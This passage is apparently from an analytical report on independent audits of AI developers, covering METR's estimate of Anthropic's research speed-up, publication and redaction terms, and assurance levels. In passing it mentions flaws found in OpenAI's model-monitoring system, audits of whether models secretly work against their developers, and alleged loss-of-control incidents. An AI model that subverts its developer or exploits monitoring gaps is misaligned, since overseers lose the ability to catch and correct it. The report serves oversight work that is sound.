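| METR's review of the August report, 5 November | Private version of the report and the same internal data | As above | Risk low, threshold plausibly crossed by July |

### How firm the November estimate is

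The estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

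The result also depends on the earlier period being a fair baseline. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the first explanation is right, part of the measured acceleration did not happen. If Anthropic's true pace before October 2025 was about a third faster than the scores suggested, that alone would lower the estimate from 1.9 to roughly 1.4.

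METR also had evidence that pointed the same way but was hard to interpret. In informal polls on Slack, staff using the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive at their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double what they had said about a previous model a few months earlier. According to Brinsa, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. That caution is justified, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run. One interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

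METR judged overall that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Most, but not all, of the team held this view. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. An outside tester could hardly have reached that conclusion, because it requires knowing how much compute Anthropic used.

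### How much of the difference came from access

Much of the apparent conflict between the September and November findings comes from different definitions. The ten-day test in September found that Opus 5.5 was unlikely to automate AI research fully. METR's view in November, after eleven weeks of access, confirmed this. It still believed that AI could not make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

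Anthropic's statement in the system card also fits METR's later numbers better than the headlines suggest. Anthropic denied a doubling *attributable to AI*, while METR's 1.9 covered acceleration from every cause. If the old pace is set to 1, the increase is 0.9, and if AI accounts for 80% of that, AI's share is 0.72. Without AI's share the current pace would be 1.18, so AI is multiplying it by 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. The two ends of METR's interval give about 1.4 and 2.1. This leaves out the help that AI was already giving before October 2025, so the right figure is somewhat higher, but it could easily be below 2, in which case Anthropic's statement was true.

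Newer models explain a smaller part of the difference. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. Most of the acceleration was therefore visible before these models were added.

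The newer models mattered more for interpreting the trend. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with the release of its Mythos model, and had otherwise continued at the old rate. The internal models made a lasting change look more likely. It is hard to say whether this reflects time or access. The models were new, but nobody outside the company could have included them, however long they waited, unless Anthropic supplied the scores.

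Anthropic's August Risk Report allows a much cleaner comparison, because its public and private versions described the same models on the same date and used the same threshold, a twofold speedup in research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that research was faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, yet it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

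A reviewer with only the public text would have read that the company had not reached a threshold, while the private text showed that the company was very close and unsure whether it had crossed it. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because METR wrote its review in November, and its view of what had been plausible in July may have been influenced by knowing about the progress made since.

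METR learned mostly about Anthropic's own doubts by reading the private version of the report. Reading an unredacted report takes days rather than eleven weeks, and it requires no office space or company laptop. When a developer claims that it has not crossed a numerical threshold, an auditor should first ask for the developer's own best estimate and how sure the developer is of it.

The longer study was still worth doing, because without it METR would have had to take Anthropic's figures largely on trust and could not have ruled out training compute as the cause. METR also looked for limits on compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next 12 months. It found no convincing evidence of any, but its understanding changed several times as more detailed information arrived. An audit that stopped after three weeks might have reached a different conclusion,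 and METR said it was still not confident in its own.

Even without access, outsiders had some reason to doubt the claim of "not yet by a factor of 2". In July, Kwa (2026), giving his own views on METR's site, started from Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The estimate justified a closer look at the claim, although others at METR disagreed, and a researcher's output is not the same as the pace at which models improve, because research also needs compute.

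### Where even the longer study stopped

Anthropic gave METR most of what it asked for, but in a few cases withheld information that it considered too sensitive. The interviews also excluded some topics. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. According to Brinsa, METR had not asked to try those models. It worked from Anthropic's records of their scores. For the models that mattered most, METR was therefore in a worse position in one respect than in September, when it could run its own tasks.

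Like METR, EY relied on its client's records when it audited Wirecard. There is no sign that METR was given false records, and it could ask the researchers who produced the numbers to explain them.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check was on how the company divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety. A reader can't infer much from this, because there are innocent explanations, such as the sensitivity of the figures. But the public knows about it only because METR disclosed it. If auditors reported only the questions they had finished answering, a developer could withdraw any question that was going badly without the public knowing.

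### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended significantly on them. A table in the public report lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. The withheld material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and the detailed description of what data METR had seen.

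These rules protect METR's conclusion better than they protect the published evidence for it. Anthropic could decide which supporting facts the public would see, although it could not make METR say that the pace was 1.5 times the old one. A selection of true facts can mislead. METR's right to describe the redactions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because METR found some of them hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

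METR said the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. It explained that this was a particular problem here because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers have to trust METR to weigh conflicting evidence well, which is harder than copying one decisive measurement correctly, and METR's own staff did not fully agree. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but other competent readers could have reached a lower estimate from the same evidence.

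Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued against revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up, because the information was commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said it was still weighing the trade-off.

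The second reason is serious because if a particular way of using AI in research had doubled a company's pace, publishing the details could well lead competitors to copy it. The commercial reason was also unusually strong at the time, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. But both reasons support the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which passages would have stayed in if safety had been the only consideration. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

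Neither reason rules out showing the full report to more people who are bound to secrecy. A second reviewer that Anthropic had not chosen could read the 100 pages and say whether they supported METR's conclusions and whether the redactions went further than necessary. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the report. Congress could act on the evidence, though it would probably be less skilled at judging it.

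The September summary had no visible redactions, but Anthropic could edit the wording, and readers can't see any edits. METR's signature shows that it found the final text acceptable, but not what the first draft said. A redacted report with an independent verdict may be more useful to readers than an unredacted one that both parties approved, because the redactions at least show where to be careful.

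### What adverse findings say about the auditor

METR has published several findings that its host developers might have preferred to keep quiet. It found that the February report did not support its conclusion, that the August report understated the acceleration, and that OpenAI's monitoring had weaknesses. These findings are evidence of METR's independence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much the developers minded publication.

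Suppose half of all auditors are candid and publish 90% of findings unwelcome to the developer, while the other half are pliable and publish 40%. A reader who sees one such finding should raise the probability that the auditor is candid from 50% to about 69%. A second, independent finding should raise it to about 84%. Findings the developer hardly minds are weaker evidence, because a pliable auditor has little reason to withhold them. If pliable auditors publish 80% of these and candid ones still publish 90%, seeing one raises the probability from 50% to only about 53%.

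The November finding that Anthropic was moving twice as fast is probably weaker evidence of METR's independence than it seems, because a pliable auditor might have published it too. The finding was alarming for safety, but not obviously bad for a company about to offer shares. Anthropic's chief executive had already written in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

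Other parts of the November documents were less favourable to Anthropic, so they are better evidence about METR. METR told the public that an earlier Anthropic report had understated the acceleration and that the company had hidden most of the best evidence. It also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. It published the criticism anyway, so it either judged this risk to be small or accepted it.

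METR also disclosed a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The disclosure is to METR's credit, and it shows how small the pool of qualified people is.

In its review of the August report, METR made criticisms but agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low. METR may have believed both, and the two are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to come before the danger. But an auditor trying to soften its criticism would have written something similar. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, was blunter in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. She wrote that, from her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her colleagues' more cautious wording may reflect their disagreements, or the difference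 between July's models and October's.

The published weaknesses were in OpenAI's system on or before 21 July, and OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production. Withholding details until a company has fixed a flaw is normal and sensible in computer security, but it also makes the finding much less damaging to the company. A better test of candour would be an auditor reporting that a flaw was still there after the developer had said it was fixed.

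### A small sample that developers chose

All of these audits took place because a developer agreed to them. Anthropic invited METR to study acceleration, and four companies joined the Frontier Risk Report. The published audits therefore leave out companies that refused and questions that developers would not let auditors investigate. If companies are most willing to be audited when they expect a tolerable result, the published findings will make the industry look better than it is. The Hugging Face inquiry is a partial exception because Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret.

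Nearly all the evidence also comes from one auditor, METR. Its staff share methods, funders and probably many assumptions, so a mistake in one of its audits may well appear in the others. Its record provides little evidence of how a less scrupulous for-profit firm would behave under the same terms, or how METR would behave if a single developer supplied most of its work.

Suppressed findings don't appear in published reports, so the suppression rate is nearly impossible to estimate from them. Even a perfect record would settle little with so few cases. If auditors were known to have found and reported a serious problem in each of five randomly chosen audits, the true suppression rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. The actual audits weren't randomly chosen, and outsiders can't establish what the auditors left out.

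The record also doesn't provide a detection rate. We can't say the September test missed something without knowing that the November assessment was right, and that assessment treated any value from 1.3 to 3 as unsurprising. The comparison shows that access changed what METR could say about Anthropic's position near a threshold, but not how often auditors with similar access would get such questions wrong.

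Anthropic promised its own analysis of the pace of progress, including where it stood against its policy. Readers would be able to compare that analysis with METR's estimate, though Anthropic has the most at stake. Later audits of the same question may be harder. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which means that the best models score near the maximum and further improvement hardly shows. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes public models' abilities in AI research as getting harder to measure too. An auditor that could rely on benchmark scores in 2026 may soon need more internal data to answer the same question equally well.

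## What auditors' agreements with developers allow them to see, ask and publish

An auditor that needs internal data has to get it from the developer, on terms the developer accepts. A reader who knows those terms can often work out which bad news would have reached the public. In 2026, auditors and developers disclosed more of these terms than before.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded with the same pledge on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz.

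The promise also covered publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". Neither phrase makes clear who controls the evidence. A developer could let an auditor publish a conclusion, delete most of the reasons for it, and arguably still keep Amodei's promise as he worded it.

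Two people familiar with Anthropic's and OpenAI's talks with evaluators told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

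OpenAI's account doesn't match the pilot that METR and Redwood Research had run there in July and August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups gave OpenAI a full 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. The two groups expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

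### What a veto does

The terms had been even stricter a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and the assessor's own work on them. One excerpt also listed the agreement's terms as confidential, so an assessor bound by it could not freely tell readers that OpenAI had a veto. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it deserves some credit for printing the clauses.

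A developer's veto over publication can keep correct warnings from the public without making published endorsements less reliable. In the earlier example of 100 claims, 80 of them true, the strong auditor endorsed 76 true claims and 2 false ones, and it would endorse the same 78 if developers had a veto. But developers could block the reports on the other 22 claims, 18 of which are false, so the public could lose 18 correct warnings.

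That calculation assumes that the developer's veto doesn't change what the auditor writes. An auditor that needs approval for the whole text has a reason to choose wording the developer will approve, and if it does, its endorsements become less reliable too. A veto also lets developers shop for auditors, as described earlier.

Some earlier arrangements worked differently. For the Frontier Risk Report of early 2026, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies therefore controlled which non-public facts were published but not, at least formally, what METR concluded. Most of the autumn agreements divided control in a similar way.

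### Anthropic's agreement with METR

The six METR employees who began work at Anthropic in October have the broadest terms in any of these agreements. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, according to Reuters. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

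Boero (2026) wrote in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. This is fair with respect to METR's conclusions, but how much evidence METR can publish depends on what "narrowly defined" means in practice. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture among the categories that Anthropic may remove. If the list were complete, METR could publish estimates of computing power and algorithmic progress. But Anthropic's own announcement gives compute and training information as examples of things too sensitive to share publicly.

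Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's November report on the pace of research, but it did so under a much wider right than the October agreement gives, so the report doesn't settle the question. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project was separate from the evaluators the company was welcoming under Amodei's commitment. METR's first risk assessment under the October terms will be a better test.

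Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison works for access but much less well for independence, because Anthropic chose METR, while a bank doesn't get to pick the regulator its inspectors work for.

METR's terms don't apply to Anthropic's other evaluators. The company is setting up three tiers:

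| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First (SecureBio) | What it needs for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment staff see | Much the same as in the second tier |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has a veto over the result, but it has announced that the review is under way, so readers would notice if no review appeared.

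A more concerning feature of this tier is that Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. This gives SecureBio a reason to be less candid in its report. A trial period makes sense when a company doesn't yet know how well an outsider protects secrets, but SecureBio isn't a complete newcomer, since it had already published a pilot review of the previous risk report.

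### OpenAI's first phase

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research is to investigate whether models secretly work against their developer's intentions. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Transluce is to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training.

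Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they will see relevant code and datasets, results of training runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of models, which they can question. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, or for security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

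METR can choose its own priorities, but only within one training run, which OpenAI picked. That run is OpenAI's largest, a sensible choice rather than an easy one, because its models are likely to be among the most capable. A clean result would still provide little evidence about the other runs. In November, there was only preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

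Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the contracts. Starting in early December, Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, a large number of transcripts from past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

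| Clause | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI and Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Excluded material | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds as infeasible, insecure or proprietary | Anything OpenAI declines to provide |
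| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance |
| Conclusions | METR decides | Apollo decides | Transluce decides, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
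| What the auditor may say about redactions | Whether it thinks they are justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

### Hidden and disclosed redactions

The last row of the table matters more to a reader than it may seem to. Suppose an auditor endorses a claim, but its draft report includes a passage that weakens the endorsement in 60% of cases where the claim is false and 10% where it is true. The developer removes every such passage if it can, and also removes harmless trade secrets from half of all reports. Suppose also that, before seeing the report, a reader thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true.

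| What the developer removes, and what readers learn about it | Belief if the report looks clean | Belief if the reader sees a warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 90% | 40% |
| Passages removed without a trace | 80% | no sign ever appears |
| Passages removed and marked, with no comment | 90% | 73% |
| Passages removed and marked, and the auditor says whether they weaken its verdict | 90% | 40% |

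When redactions are hidden, every report looks clean, so a clean report gives readers no reason to change their minds. Marking the redactions helps, but readers still can't tell what a mark means, because most redactions may be innocent. The auditor can tell them, without revealing any secrets, by adding a sentence that says whether the redaction is innocent. The developer then can't raise readers' confidence by removing an unfavorable passage.

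OpenAI's promise to Apollo not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable is useful but hard to enforce, because an unfavourable passage will often also contain something confidential. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. METR may go further with Anthropic and argue publicly that a removal was unjustified. This right mainly affects Anthropic, which has to expect a public objection if it redacts too much. METR had already made this kind of judgement before the October agreement. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) compared the public text with the unredacted one and assessed the redactions on four criteria.

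All this depends on the auditor's judgement of what matters. In the example, the auditor always knows whether a passage weakens its verdict. When the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, as METR said of its November report, readers learn much less from the sentence "our conclusions depend on redacted material".

### Results on models that only the company uses

Transluce's contract lets it examine at least one internal-only model but bars it from publishing anything about the results. The public part of its report would look the same whether that model behaved well or badly, so it provides no evidence about the model, however good Transluce's work is. No statement about redactions can fix this. In the notation used earlier, the contract sets the suppression rate for such findings at 100%.

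This is a real loss, because outsiders can test released models anyway. Part of the point of going inside is to study the others.

Transluce will give its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and can also bring it disputes about access and redactions. OpenAI's executives can't keep a bad result from the committee, which could act on it. But the public can't tell whether the committee received a warning, and the committee might decide not to act on one.

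The contracts that OpenAI published in 2025 counted a model as non-public if it was still unreleased on the proposed date of publication. If the new agreement uses a similar definition, Transluce could publish its results once OpenAI released the model, but the audience would not be able to weigh them before the release.

### Whom the auditor may talk to

Auditors often learn what to look for from interviews. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help an evaluator find its blind spots. Only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to her to be allowed to talk to staff at all. Apollo can talk freely only to people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation gets substantive.

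Suppose 10 of a company's 200 researchers know about a fault, and an auditor interviews 15 of them. If the auditor picks the 15 at random, it has about a 55% chance of reaching at least one who knows. If the developer picks them, it can reduce that chance to zero by leaving out the 10, provided it knows who they are. A list drawn up in good faith can have a similar effect, because managers tend to suggest experienced people who explain the system well, and the person who knows most about the fault may be a junior engineer on another team.

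Auditors can also learn about problems from unplanned conversations with employees. If each of the ten employees had a 20% chance of approaching the auditor in confidence, the auditor would hear from at least one of them 89% of the time. If having to involve the employer cut that chance to 2%, the auditor would hear from someone only 18% of the time. These probabilities are guesses, but few employees would be as willing to report a problem if the company had to know about the conversation first.

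OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list, which helps when they already know whom to ask for. Apollo is also allowed to report questions it couldn't assess, so outsiders can see where a refusal left a gap.

Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to the terms that Mowshowitz reproduces.

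Such a rule makes sense because employees can be wrong or have a grudge, and an auditor that published every complaint would raise many false alarms. An attestation is also stronger evidence than an anonymous remark, since a company that signs a false statement takes a legal risk. The same risk gives OpenAI a reason to refuse even when the engineer is right. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement over what the state called a loss of control in 80 incidents, and a company in court has good reason to be careful about what it confirms in writing. A refusal is therefore only modest evidence that the unconfirmed information is true, but it is still more informative than silence if Apollo uses its right to report refusals every time.

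### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many safety researchers thought it hadn't. Von Arx added that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had given each assessor different terms and described the assessments as "collaborations" when they ought to be independent investigations. (The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Mowshowitz thought people should be glad that OpenAI was voluntarily letting in credible partners, but that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. He noticed that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House document signed in September and did not mention Altman's pledge.

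OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurances, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The access OpenAI gives auditors is deep compared with anything it had agreed to a year earlier, but it isn't employee-like. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's, and an auditor has little reason to understate the access it has negotiated. Altman himself set the standard of employee-like access, so the absence of an industry standard is a weak excuse for missing it. OpenAI came closer to keeping its word on publication, because Apollo and Transluce control their own conclusions.

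The agreements also give auditors less than they asked for. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and of limits on access. It also wanted access to training code and simulation tools. Anthropic's terms, announced a day later, match much of this, apart from the excluded categories. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope of METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it considered essential, and called the pilot a first step towards broader access and disclosure.

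*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with a detailed report at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate concerns. Neither pilot is continuous. Apollo's lasts four months and will produce two reports, and Transluce's lasts six weeks and will produce one. A drawback of a fixed period is that the company knows when the outside assessors will leave. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details.

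Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI comes close to the remedy suggested earlier for auditors who can use poor access as an excuse. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then assume a lower detection rate for the claims that the missing material would have tested. Publishing the refusals also slightly discourages OpenAI from making them.

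### Why developers want limits

The developers' main worry is that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI compete closely, both may go public, and METR works with both. An evaluator who has seen how one company speeds up its research would still have that knowledge when working with the other. According to The Indian Express, the measures under discussion included having the company's employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

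Barring auditors from working with rival developers would hurt the people who rely on their audits. Few groups can do this work, and each developer would have even fewer to choose from. An auditor confined to one company would depend on that company for most of its access and couldn't compare its safeguards with a rival's. Sending different people to each company and keeping their notes apart would protect most secrets with less harm to audits. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could limit the damage if someone moves to a rival.

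Auditors may also learn less when the developer's staff observe them. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers' devices never left the building. The rule about devices probably did little harm to the audit, but an escort could do more, because an engineer may not mention a broken monitor when a colleague can hear.

Security is a better argument for limits on auditors than critics sometimes acknowledge. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models. Such a key doesn't expose a developer's secrets, but an organisation that held detailed notes from several developers would attract more determined thieves. That risk supports rules about devices and where people work, but not a developer's veto over conclusions, which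 contain little that a thief could use.

Facts that are both secret and relevant to risk, such as the causes of Anthropic's speed-up, are the hard cases, because no contract wording can make them safe to publish. The remedy suggested earlier is a second reader who is bound to secrecy, and Transluce's complete report to the OpenAI Foundation's committee is a limited version of it.

### Who pays the auditors

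METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, though developers have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for its research and engineering. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers the computing, devices and temporary workspace. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers payment to all its outside assessors and that some decline. It also said that payment never depends on the results, but an auditor may still hope to be invited back.

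Commercial auditors are also entering the field. In September, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would evaluate its models and test its safeguards (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the embedded evaluators. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

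Under Anthropic's own standard, published a month later, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may well meet this standard, because most of its income comes from other clients, and the theory of ratings inflation suggests that such an auditor has less reason to report overly favourable findings. But Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and a damaging report on a leading model might discourage those same clients from buying that help. It therefore has an interest in reassuring findings even without Anthropic's fee.

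Goodfire is the hardest of OpenAI's four to regard as an auditor. OpenAI says Goodfire's main task is to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment, and that the primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but as an auditor Goodfire would be judging training runs it had helped to fix.

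Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders value their independence. But a possible future offer on that scale would be worth far more than any audit fee, and a harsh public report could make one less likely. Someone deciding whether to rely on a Goodfire endorsement of OpenAI would want to know whether the two companies had ruled out a sale for some years, for example through a cooling-off clause.

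## Standards and laws for auditors of AI developers

The terms in private contracts vary by auditor, and a developer that dislikes them can refuse to sign. Standards and laws could set a minimum for everyone. By the end of 2026, researchers had proposed a scale for grading AI audits, Illinois had passed a law requiring annual audits, and California had passed two laws about auditors.

### Four levels of assurance

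Brundage and colleagues propose giving each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how far to rely on it. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and in how much it has to take on trust:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through black-box access, with its written reasoning and the option to switch filters off; a little internal information | Most of what the company says |
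| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews with staff | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, decision or relevant employee | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | That nobody has a completely new way of cheating |

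An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, but not a gap between the company's documented and actual practices. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, so it can catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but it would probably miss a secret training run. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea for this level from the verification of arms control treaties.

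They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. When they wrote, in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved, and they thought AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026. They considered the top two levels infeasible until at least 2027. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for higher levels.

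SecureBio's four days with Astra fell well short of even AAL-1. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic is harder to place because METR had interviews and computing records, as at AAL-2, but couldn't run the newest models itself, which an AAL-1 auditor normally could. Giving each claim its own AAL would describe such an audit better than giving the whole audit a single one.

The scale applies to companies as well as models, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about its developer. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens:

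- The auditor examines the flagship product, while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company.
- The developer changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the model is the same but the system isn't.
- Each component is safe by itself, but the combination is dangerous.
- The public service is secure, but the computers that store the model's weights are not, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

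### Whether anyone has measured the levels

The levels rest on expert judgement. Brundage and colleagues list what each kind of audit should and shouldn't be able to detect, but they give no detection rates, and the experiments described earlier couldn't provide them. AuditBench's AI auditor did much better with the same black-box techniques when it had help writing prompts, and two AAL-1 audits could differ just as much in what they detect.

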